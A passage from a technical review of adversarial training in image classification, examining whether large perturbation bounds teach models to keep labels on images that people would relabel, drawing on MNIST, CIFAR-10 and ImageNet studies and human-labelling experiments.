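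At a budget of 0.3, the person editing images by hand did little better than the algorithm, but at 0.4 the success rate of the hand edits more than tripled. The likely reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. With a budget of 0.3, a person can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the old stroke is still much brighter. With a budget of 0.4, the strokes end up at 0.6 and 0.4, which are much closer. Mądry's group had trained their well-known MNIST model at 0.3, just below this jump. The 26% success rate of hand edits at 0.3 is a lower bound, since a more skilled editor might have changed more of the labels.

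### Which models agreed with people

Tramèr's group gave the label-changing images to six models, each with 99% accuracy on unmodified images. One was an undefended ResNet-18, a common image network. Two were adversarially trained with PGD, one at an L∞ bound of 0.3 and the other at an L2 bound of 2. The other three were L0 Sparse, a defence against changes to a few pixels; ABS (analysis by synthesis), which compares the image with what a generative model of each digit can produce; and Binary-ABS, a version of ABS for black-and-white pixels.

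In the table, "robust" is the usual robust accuracy. "Agrees" is the share of label-changing images on which the model gave the new human label. The L0 attack used to measure robust accuracy could change up to 25 pixels.

| Model | L∞ 0.3: robust | L∞ 0.3: agrees | L∞ 0.4: robust | L∞ 0.4: agrees | L0: robust | L0: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% | 80% |
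| PGD, L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* | 0% | 56%* |
| PGD, L2 2 | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* | 40% | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| L0 Sparse | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* | 45% | 38% |

An asterisk means that the images exceed the limits the defence was built for. For example, the model trained at 0.3 comes with no claim about images at a distance of 0.4. The L0 images are also outside its bound, because they change individual pixels by more than half the range. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has an L2 size of 8.4, over four times the bound of the L2-trained model. The models' answers in these cells still disagree with people's, but the images are not successful attacks on the defences.

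At an L∞ distance of 0.3, the two most robust models never agreed with people on the label-changing images, while the undefended model agreed on 33% of them. The attack produced only 21 label-changing images at this distance, so 33% is about seven images. Chance is a lesser concern, because if the undefended model and a robust one were equally likely to be the one that agreed with people, all seven differences would go the same way only about once in 64 tries.

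A bigger problem is that the undefended network has a different architecture from the adversarially trained one. In the tests by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended model agreed with people on 0% of the L∞ images and 54% of the L0 images, and the L∞-trained model did no worse, at 0% and 56%. The apparent harm from adversarial training therefore depends on which undefended network is the baseline.

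The ranking is not perfectly consistent either. Binary-ABS was the most robust model against L0 changes, yet it agreed with people on L0 images more often than L0 Sparse or the L2-trained model did. The undefended model also did better at 0.4 than at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explained that a larger change is more likely to alter any model's answer, so a label-changing image closer to the original is a harder test.

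### Raising the training bound step by step

Varying only the training bound avoids the baseline problem. Tramèr's group trained networks with the same architecture at L∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4. As the bound rose, the networks agreed less often with people on the label-changing L∞ images. The same happened on the L0 images when the group trained with L1, the sum of all pixel changes, as a stand-in for L0.

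The usual robustness scores improved over the same range. Against PGD at 0.3, robust accuracy was 6% after training at 0.2 and 92% after training at 0.3. Against PGD at 0.4, it was 7% after training at 0.3 and 90% after training at 0.4. Choosing networks by these scores alone would favor those that agreed least with people on the altered digits.

Invariance errors also occurred on images perturbed beyond the training bound. A network trained at 0.2 had almost no resistance to ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it made more invariance errors than the undefended network on images at 0.3 and 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues reported the same pattern even for models robust only to perturbations below 0.1.

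This result is hard to explain by wrong inherited labels. At a bound of 0.1, training can fade a white stroke only to 0.9 and draw a new one only at 0.1, so it should hardly ever change which digit a person sees. Nobody asked people to label digits at that distance, but nearly all of the inherited labels must be correct. If the network still becomes more invariant, it has probably learned from correct labels to ignore faint strokes, and also ignores strokes strong enough for people to notice. Wrong labels may add to the effect at 0.3 and 0.4, but the sweep can't separate the two causes.

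The altered digits also differ from those the networks saw in training. The attack moves an image towards a chosen digit, whereas PGD moves it to increase the current network's loss. The study therefore shows that label-changing images exist within the bound and that robust models get them wrong, but it doesn't measure how often PGD produced such images during training.

### A correct proof about the wrong label

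Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the bound can change the model's answer on a given image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) published a model certified at an L∞ bound of 0.4. For 87% of MNIST test images, they proved that the model gives the original label to every image within that distance.

Tramèr's group ran this model on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that had not fooled anyone. The model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human label on only 63% of the images (60% in their introduction). On the 50 handmade images, its label matched the human label 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

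People changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that always repeated the original label would also score 63% and 12%. The low scores are due more to the choice of 0.4 as the bound than to anything peculiar to this model, because any other model that kept its answers fixed across that distance would have failed in the same way.

The certificate can help prove that the errors are common. If the 50 handmade digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a label-changing image within 0.4. The model provably keeps its answer throughout that distance on 87% of digits. Since 88 + 87 exceeds 100 by 75, at least 75% of digits belong to both groups, and the model must make an invariance error within the bound on each of them. Its worst-case accuracy against human labels is therefore at most 25%, even though the proof of 87% is correct.

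### Adding rotated and shifted digits

MNIST digits are all centred and upright, which leaves gaps in the training data. One way to fill them is augmentation, which adds copies of the training images altered in ways known to preserve the label. The feature model of Tramèr and colleagues had already implied the same remedy.

One experiment on MNIST combined adversarial training with rotations and small shifts. For each training image, the algorithm sampled ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained the network on the resulting image with the highest loss. A shifted 4 may lie closer to some 9 than any centred 4 does. If the regions of permitted perturbations around the two images overlap, the labels conflict in the overlap, as in the line example.

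Training became harder as the bound grew, as the researchers had expected. At bounds of 0.25 and above, it converged only if they started at 0.2 and raised the bound by 0.05 every five epochs (passes through the training data). Robust accuracy against the combined attack also fell as the bound rose. On label-changing images at 0.4, networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often than those trained without it, but the ones trained at large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

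Part of the improvement may come from the design of the test. The attack that produced the label-changing images also rotates and shifts digits, so the augmented networks had already been trained on similar shapes. Still, the experiment suggests that a bound may be too large if a network reaches high robust accuracy at that bound on tidy data but performs poorly once the data include harmless rotations and shifts.

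### Larger bounds on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, robust models kept 99% clean accuracy while disagreeing with people about altered digits. The harm from large bounds is easier to see on CIFAR-10 photographs. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared training at the usual L∞ bound of 8/255 with training at 16/255. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, a strong variant of PGD, at 16/255.

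| Method | Training bound | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| Standard (PGD) | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

Addepalli and colleagues blamed conflicting labels. In their example, an attack at 16/255 made a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label was still "frog". They argued that teaching a network that such images are frogs interferes with its learning about real deer. They judged by eye, without collecting human labels, that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible, that some at 16/255 alter what people see, and that many at 32/255 change the class.

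There are at least two other explanations. A network may be too small to give constant answers over larger regions, even when every label is correct. Or gradient descent may fail to find a good solution that exists, because strong perturbations early in training leave the network with little to learn from.

The TRADES results point to the second explanation. If the network had merely learned to call deer-like frogs frogs, training at the larger bound should have raised its robust accuracy at 16/255. Instead, training lowered this accuracy, which it was meant to improve, from 19.27% to 10.10%. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy at 16/255 rose while clean accuracy fell, which fits any of the three explanations.

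Raising the perturbation bound gradually during training also helps a great deal. Addepalli and colleagues trained one network with a fixed bound of 16/255 and another with a bound that rose from 4/255 to 16/255 by the end. They also combined the rising bound with their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which is designed to avoid training the network to keep the original label on images that people would label differently. All three runs used the same small ResNet-18 network, and both robustness columns here come from the GAMA attack.

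| Training up to 16/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |
| Rising bound | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Rising bound with oracle alignment | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

The rising bound accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points of clean accuracy gained, although both runs end at the same bound and use inherited labels throughout. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy is due to difficult optimisation. The comparison is confounded, however, because training with a rising bound gets near 16/255 only in the last epochs and so includes fewer images that might have changed class.

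Another schedule, Extended Adversarial Training, gives clearer evidence. It trains a network at 8/255 first and then for only five epochs at 16/255. Shaeiri and colleagues developed it after finding that the loss stops improving early at large bounds. Addepalli and colleagues combined it with AWP, a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Compared with AWP trained at 16/255 throughout, clean accuracy rose from 71.63% to 75.28%, and robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.92% to 22.61%. Since both improved, the original training must have missed a better solution. If wrong labels were the whole problem, less exposure to them should have raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

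Oracle alignment added the remaining 3.1 points and lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by about two points. This would be expected if the network had stopped keeping the old label on images that now looked like something else. But the method also weakens some of the training attacks by penalising changes that a perceptual distance rates as large, and training on weaker attacks tends to raise clean accuracy whether or not any labels are wrong. The two effects can't be distinguished without human labels for the perturbed images.

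The capacity explanation has partial support. When Addepalli and colleagues removed the perceptual penalty from their method, clean accuracy was 78.47% on ResNet-18 and 83.47% on the larger WideResNet-34-10. The larger network also had longer training and stronger augmentation, so its size may not account for the full five points. Restoring the penalty raised clean accuracy by about 1.8 points on both networks. This suggests that the penalty does not help only because the small network lacks capacity, since its benefit should then have shrunk on the large one.

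At a bound of 16/255, the same perturbed image can receive two different labels only if two training images with different labels lie within 32/255 of each other. If no pair is that close, a sufficiently flexible network could in principle fit every label inherited from the original images, including wrong ones. Wrong labels could still cause it to misclassify photographs outside the training set, but the drop in clean accuracy alone is weak evidence that they did. Settling the question would require saving the perturbed images from training, asking people to label them, and retraining the network without the images whose new labels differ from the inherited ones.

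### Natural images and newer models

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off on other image collections once researchers could train strongly robust models for them. There seem to be few follow-up tests on photographs. One obstacle is that the attack needs images that line up pixel by pixel. Two handwritten digits can share most of their strokes, but photographs of a frog and a deer rarely line up this way. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that adversarially trained networks might help generate suitable examples, since attacks on such networks can gradually turn a picture from one class into another.

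Studies of newer models have mostly tested for the opposite error, excessive sensitivity to changes that don't alter the class. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) evaluated 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used alterations meant to leave the class unchanged, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. Six people still recognised more than 93% of the pictures under a pattern that fooled many of the models, so the models' mistakes were sensitivity errors. The study did not test whether the models would notice a real change of class.

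*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* comes closer to a test of invariance on photographs. At an L2 distance of 16, the largest tried on CIFAR-10, its attack left the model's answer unchanged on 100% of images for both an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 45% robust accuracy. Because the attack tailors each image to the model and succeeds every time, the result doesn't show which network is more invariant.

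The human part of that study was a pilot with five people, who identified 85% of the unaltered photographs. They identified only 8% of the altered images at a distance of 16 and answered "cannot tell" in 83% of those trials. Most of these images no longer looked like anything, so they don't count as invariance errors under the definition of Tramèr and colleagues. At a distance of 2.5, five times the usual L2 bound for CIFAR-10, the participants still identified 88% of the images, but that figure is based on only 17 judgements, and the attack was not designed to change what people saw.

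## The case that small bounds are safe and bring models closer to human vision

The digits on which people changed their answers had been altered by 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. The usual L∞ bound for CIFAR-10 photographs is about a tenth of that, and the usual bound for ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 bound. At these smaller bounds, defenders of adversarial training can argue that almost every inherited label is correct, and that the training stops models from relying on patterns people cannot see. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that robust models should be closer to human vision because people also ignore the changes used in training. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared training for robustness to using convolutional layers, which engineers introduced so that a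 network would respond the same way wherever an object appears in the picture.

### Discarding patterns that people do not see

Tsipras and colleagues illustrated the argument with an artificial task in which each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. Each of many faint features, say 10,000, averages only 0.04 in the direction of the class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single faint feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the class more than 99% of the time.

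Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the faint features. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 changes their average from 0.04 to −0.04, and accuracy falls below 1%. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature. Adversarial training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate, both on clean inputs and under any L∞ attack smaller than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

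All the labels in this task are correct, but adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy because it discards faint features that predict the class. This is another reason not to treat a drop in clean accuracy on photographs as a sign of wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes similar settings where the loss is avoidable, because a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and only robust training finds it.

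The argument assumes that people use the features that survive an attack. In the artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues, people ignored the feature that survived. Theory can't settle which of the two tasks is more like real photographs, so the case for small bounds depends on experiments.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels as pictures, only rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other features that people notice for adversarially trained ones. Researchers now call such feature-following gradients perceptually aligned.

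The group then ran PGD with bounds mostly much larger than those used in training. On ordinary networks, the resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals. On robust networks, they took on features of another class and often looked like members of that class. Blending the original with the final image in different proportions gave a smooth transition between the two classes. Until then, such transitions had mostly required generative models or hand-designed methods. The results fit the earlier remark by Mądry and colleagues that large L2 attacks on their robust MNIST network could confuse people too.

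The table compares the bounds that Tsipras and colleagues used for training with those they used for the pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad animal classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, training | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
| L2, pictures | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |
| L∞, training | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
| L∞, pictures | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

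They acknowledged that changes within the bounds used for the pictures could truly change an image's class, which would make training at those bounds impossible. On photographs, they trained at bounds 8 to 50 times smaller. On MNIST, though, the L∞ bound was the same for training and for the pictures, so they did train at a bound they had acknowledged could change an image's class.

Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and called their experiments exploratory. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures how similar each model's gradients are to an estimate of the score, which is the direction in pixel space that makes an image more probable given the data. It measures similarity with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, excessively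 robust models lost both accuracy and perceptual alignment. Moderately robust models therefore have aligned gradients, but raising the bound further can make them lose that alignment.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives a partial explanation using a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points. Robust training turns the classifier's gradient towards the line that joins the centres of the clouds, so following the gradient moves a point from one class towards the other. But the centres depend on the data, so the gradient will match human perception only if the data match it too.

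### Robust representations

Engstrom and colleagues studied a network's representation of an image, meaning the values in its second-to-last layer, from which the final layer computes the answer. They took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its representation matched the second's.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered photograph could match the second one's representation while looking almost unchanged, so the network gave nearly identical representations to two pictures that people see as completely different. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered photograph came to resemble the second one. When the researchers limited the change to the photograph, the robust network's representations matched closely only when the limit was far above its training bound. The method also worked for photographs from classes absent from the network's training data.

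This seriously challenges the view that adversarial training makes models too invariant. The ordinary network was already insensitive to large differences that people notice, and training at a small bound reduced that insensitivity even for differences well beyond the bound.

Engstrom and colleagues showed examples of the altered images but did not ask participants to judge them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) collected such judgments in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* They altered random noise until a model's representation of it matched that of a target photograph, then asked people whether the result looked more like the target or the original noise. Three people completed each survey of 100 images. Participants chose the target 99.5% of the time for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at an L2 bound of 3, compared with 5.3% for an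 ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training helped some architectures less. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 1, participants chose the target 96% of the time for a ResNet-18 but only 39% for VGG16, an older design.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the search to favour images that matched the target's representation but looked unlike the target, as measured by LPIPS. In this search, almost every model, including the adversarially trained ones, gave nearly the same representation to some images that looked very different. The search started from noise and had no distance limit, so it doesn't show how many invariance errors occur within a training bound. The human surveys covered only the images from the first search.

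### Distances between images of different classes

If photographs of different classes are far apart, that alone might seem to make a small bound safe. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

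| Dataset | Bound | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the bound, so the permitted regions around these images do not overlap. Yang and colleagues proved that, for such data, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member gives a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

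They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods rather than from the data. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images but only 44% on test images, so it had fitted the inherited labels well but did not generalise. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. The later rise in the scores of robust CIFAR-10 models fits this view.

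The closest pair of differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 is 54/255 apart, so even at a bound of 16/255, no perturbed image can be within the bound of two original training images with different labels. The accuracy that networks lost at that bound must have another cause, unless the random crops and flips used in training bring some images much closer together. On MNIST, the closest such pair is 0.737 apart. Yang and colleagues used a bound of 0.1, but this separation is also enough for the more common bound of 0.3, though not for 0.4, where the regions around the closest pair overlap.

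None of this shows that the inherited labels are correct, because the distances are only between images in the dataset. On the line discussed earlier, people put the boundary at 0.5, but the nearest-class rule puts it at 0.6, midway between the two training points. Measuring the distance between those points cannot reveal the error.

The same thing happens with real images. No two MNIST training digits with different labels are closer than 0.737, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label of 26% of digits with hand edits of at most 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that some pictures of dogs may well look like cats, but wrote that such pictures rarely appear in clean datasets.

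L∞ distance also exaggerates how much photographs differ in content, because it measures only the largest difference in any pixel value. Two pictures of the same dog, one shifted slightly, can be as far apart as a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck. Large distances between photographs may therefore show only that their pixels rarely line up.

### Attacks that also change human answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched directly for nearby images that people would label differently. They trained ResNet-50 networks at L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10, and used these and an ordinary ResNet-50 to alter photographs from Restricted ImageNet. Their 119 online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine animal classes.

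The researchers concentrated on perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30. Each picture had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible L2 distance between two pictures was about 388, and two ImageNet photographs were typically about 130 apart. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly, changes every value by about 20 on a 0–255 scale, while a perturbation of 3 changes every value by about 2. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people still recognise objects under random noise of size 30.

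Perturbations designed on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations of size 30 designed on the network trained at a bound of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When perturbations were designed to steer people towards a particular class, 60% of answers matched that class, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target class, at the same distance, had no such effect. In follow-up experiments on disrupting people's answers, viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an extremely brief glimpse. The experiments did not test unhurried inspection.

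The results support training at small bounds, because they show the changes that affect a robust network also affect people. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the network did for the same disruption, so the network was still too sensitive. However, the search looked only for images that changed the network's answer, so it could not have found images that changed people's answers but not the network's.

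The results also show that a ball of radius 30 around a photograph usually contains images that people label differently. The 90% figure probably overstates how often people saw a different animal, because participants had to choose one of the nine classes even if the picture no longer looked like anything. The targeted result is better evidence, because 60% of answers matched a class chosen in advance, which chance cannot explain. Adversarial training at a bound of 30 would search for such images and give them the original label.

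The random-noise test did not reveal this. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, random noise is very unlikely to point in a direction that turns a dog into a frog, but an attack on a robust network can find one. A bound is safe only if people's answers stay the same under the worst perturbation within it, so tests with random noise can make a bound look much safer than it is.

The bounds in use are much smaller than 30. The usual one for ImageNet corresponds to an L2 distance of at most about 6. Gaziv and colleagues found strong effects on people only at perturbation sizes well above 3, the bound used to train their most effective network. So their findings are compatible with nearly all inherited labels being correct at a bound of 3.

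### Choosing a single bound just below what fools people

These findings suggest setting the training bound just below the smallest perturbation that changes people's answers. The inherited labels would then all be correct, and the model would learn to ignore as many irrelevant changes as possible.

That smallest perturbation is hard to measure. Nobody can compute the gradient of human vision, so researchers have to search with models that only approximate it. If a search finds a label-changing image at some distance, the safe bound must be smaller than that distance, but a failed search does not prove that a bound is safe. Gaziv and colleagues expected that searches using models closer to human vision would find label-changing images that theirs had missed. The safe bound also depends on the classes. Turning one breed of dog into another probably takes a smaller change than turning a dog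 into a crab, so a bound that is safe for nine broad animal classes may be too large for the thousand classes of full ImageNet. The bound would also have to be small enough for the image in the dataset whose human label is easiest to change.

The best bound may also be well below the largest safe one. Of the bounds that Gaziv and colleagues tried, a bound of 3 produced the network whose perturbations changed people's answers most efficiently. The network trained at 1 matched people less well. Training at 10 did not noticeably improve the match and made the perturbations less effective. The decline in gradient alignment among excessively robust models on ImageNet is further evidence for a smaller bound. Neither result shows whether the cause is wrong labels, limited network capacity or difficult optimisation.

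Training only on perturbations too small to change the labels people give may not prevent invariance errors, where a model keeps its label on an input that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues tested a range of bounds on MNIST and found that even networks robust only to perturbations below 0.1, which are too small to fool people, made extra invariance errors on more heavily altered digits.

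Mądry and colleagues found a possible explanation when they inspected their robust MNIST network. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Each active filter therefore rescaled the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero. The network learned this thresholding during training, and it made the network immune to small changes in dark pixels.

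A similar threshold would also suit a network trained at 0.1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a threshold of 0.5 fits the training images as well as one of 0.15. But a threshold of 0.5 also hides a stroke drawn at 0.4, which people can see.

This shortcut is unlikely to work on photographs, which contain every shade between black and white. Setting all pixels below a threshold to zero would erase detail that the network needs to classify clean images accurately. The experiments on photographs are also more favourable to small bounds, since robust networks' representations match human judgment better than those of ordinary networks. But no one seems to have repeated the MNIST test on photographs, with networks trained at several small bounds and label-changing images made independently of those networks. There is therefore good evidence that small-bound training makes photograph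 classifiers more human-like overall, but its effect on their invariance errors is largely unknown.

In 2025, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on a set of images, half of which carried the geometric patterns described earlier. The networks became much more robust to these patterns and coped with new shapes, but not with new colours. Even without such training, larger models were harder to fool. Across the models in the study, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3. These tests used visible alterations rather than small pixel bounds, so they can't show which bound would be safe. The study does cite research on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some attack images fooled people too.

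## Whether people change their answers at the bounds in use

The case for small bounds depends on people rarely changing their answers within them. Several studies have shown attacked images to people, but they used different pictures, bounds, viewing times and questions, so their results look more contradictory than they are.

### Images inside published limits

For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people online and asked each to name the digit or object in 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes. For each distance, one group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures that the researchers had altered to mislead both people and the robust networks of Mądry's group.

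For L0, a researcher edited 75 MNIST digits by hand while watching the network's answer, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm altered 100 CIFAR-10 photographs to attack the network while aiming for a low SSIM, an automatic score of how alike two images look. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Attack meant to mislead people |
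|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The people who saw the edited digits were almost as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they evidently saw a different digit. On the photographs, editing lowered confidence from about 4.4 to about 3. Many of the wrong answers on edited photographs were probably guesses, since participants had to choose one of the ten classes even when the picture no longer clearly resembled anything.

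The photographs also changed far more than current training allows. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual bound, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no published limit for L2, and they acknowledged that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Their study shows that limits used in 2018 were too loose to guarantee the original label. They also warned that, as a result, adversarial training could end up "potentially poisoning" the network.

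### Attacked photographs at 8/255

The closest test of the usual CIFAR-10 bound came out of a study of scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, then fitted a formula to the losses. For training pictures of ideal quality, it reads

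L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that remains however far anyone scales. The fit gave E = 0.48. A separate regression converts loss to robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which puts the ceiling at about 90%.

No model has come near that ceiling. The group's best model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training pictures, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, and the top model in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue has 75.28%. The prediction therefore assumes that the fitted curves hold for another 15 points. A more elaborate formula in the same study gave E = 0.52, which would convert to about 87% by the same method.

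Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people would do better than their best model, which had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified all of these attacked images at their own pace over several days, marking their confidence as low or high, and also classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a 2023 model that later ones have surpassed, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

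An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. An invalid image counted as deceptive if most raters gave the same wrong class as the network, and as ambiguous if it showed no clear object.

| Result under attack at 8/255 | Test photographs |
|---|---|
| Model kept the original label (no human check) | 7,371 |
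| Model fooled, image valid | 1,902 |
| Model fooled, image ambiguous | about 443 |
| Model fooled, image deceptive | about 284 |

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that perfect robust accuracy is impossible on this benchmark because some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

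The 90% figure reflects both the attack and pictures that were hard to begin with. The raters also misread about 11% of these photographs before any attack, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points they fell short by. The attack accounts for the other 6.6 or so. The deceptive images, on which people saw a different class, make up only 2.8% of the test set. The ambiguous images also have a bad label, but a model that keeps that label makes no invariance error.

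There were also only three raters, and they knew the dataset and the purpose of the study. Bartoldson and colleagues named this as a limitation and put some of the images into a public quiz.

The selection of images matters more. The raters never saw the 7,371 cases in which the model kept the original label, and any invariance errors would be among those. The study could therefore detect a change in the human label only when the model's label also changed, so its count of invalid images within 8/255 may be too low. The match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the raters judged attacks on only one network. Attacks on a better network would be different and might fool people more or less often.

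### From test images to training images

If a few percent of test photographs have an invalid image within 8/255, a similar share of training photographs should too, because the two sets contain the same kind of picture and training uses the same bound. Whether training reaches those images depends on the search method.

There are reasons to expect fewer wrong labels in training. Bartoldson's group trained with ten steps of PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues found that a network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so attacks on the training images succeed less often. The network also isn't yet robust early in training, and Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations designed on an ordinary network hardly affect people, so the wrong labels probably come mostly in the later epochs.

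But the rate is unlikely to be zero. In an appendix, Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse after the ten-step training attack. It looks like a dog, a horse or something in between, but its label is still "horse". This one example shows that such pictures occur, but not how often. Their best model also saw each generated picture only once or twice, so it had little chance to memorise them, and the attack should have worked about as well on them as on new pictures. With 500 million training pictures, a rate of 1% would mean five million bad labels.

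### Brief glimpses and small biases

Two Google studies are often cited as evidence that adversarial examples fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitates the human eye's blurring. They let pixels change by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the CIFAR-10 bound and eight times the ImageNet one. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns that cut visual processing short, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

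People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones or on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the cause wasn't just added noise. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time.

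Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation size that they judged would not change the class for someone with unlimited time. Their preprint, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), reports that the true class stayed obvious in most cases on longer viewing. One exception it shows is a cat altered to look like a dog, which still looks like a dog after a long look. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether that picture is objectively a dog, or a cat that fools people. For adversarial training, "cat" is the wrong label if people with plenty of time call the picture a dog.

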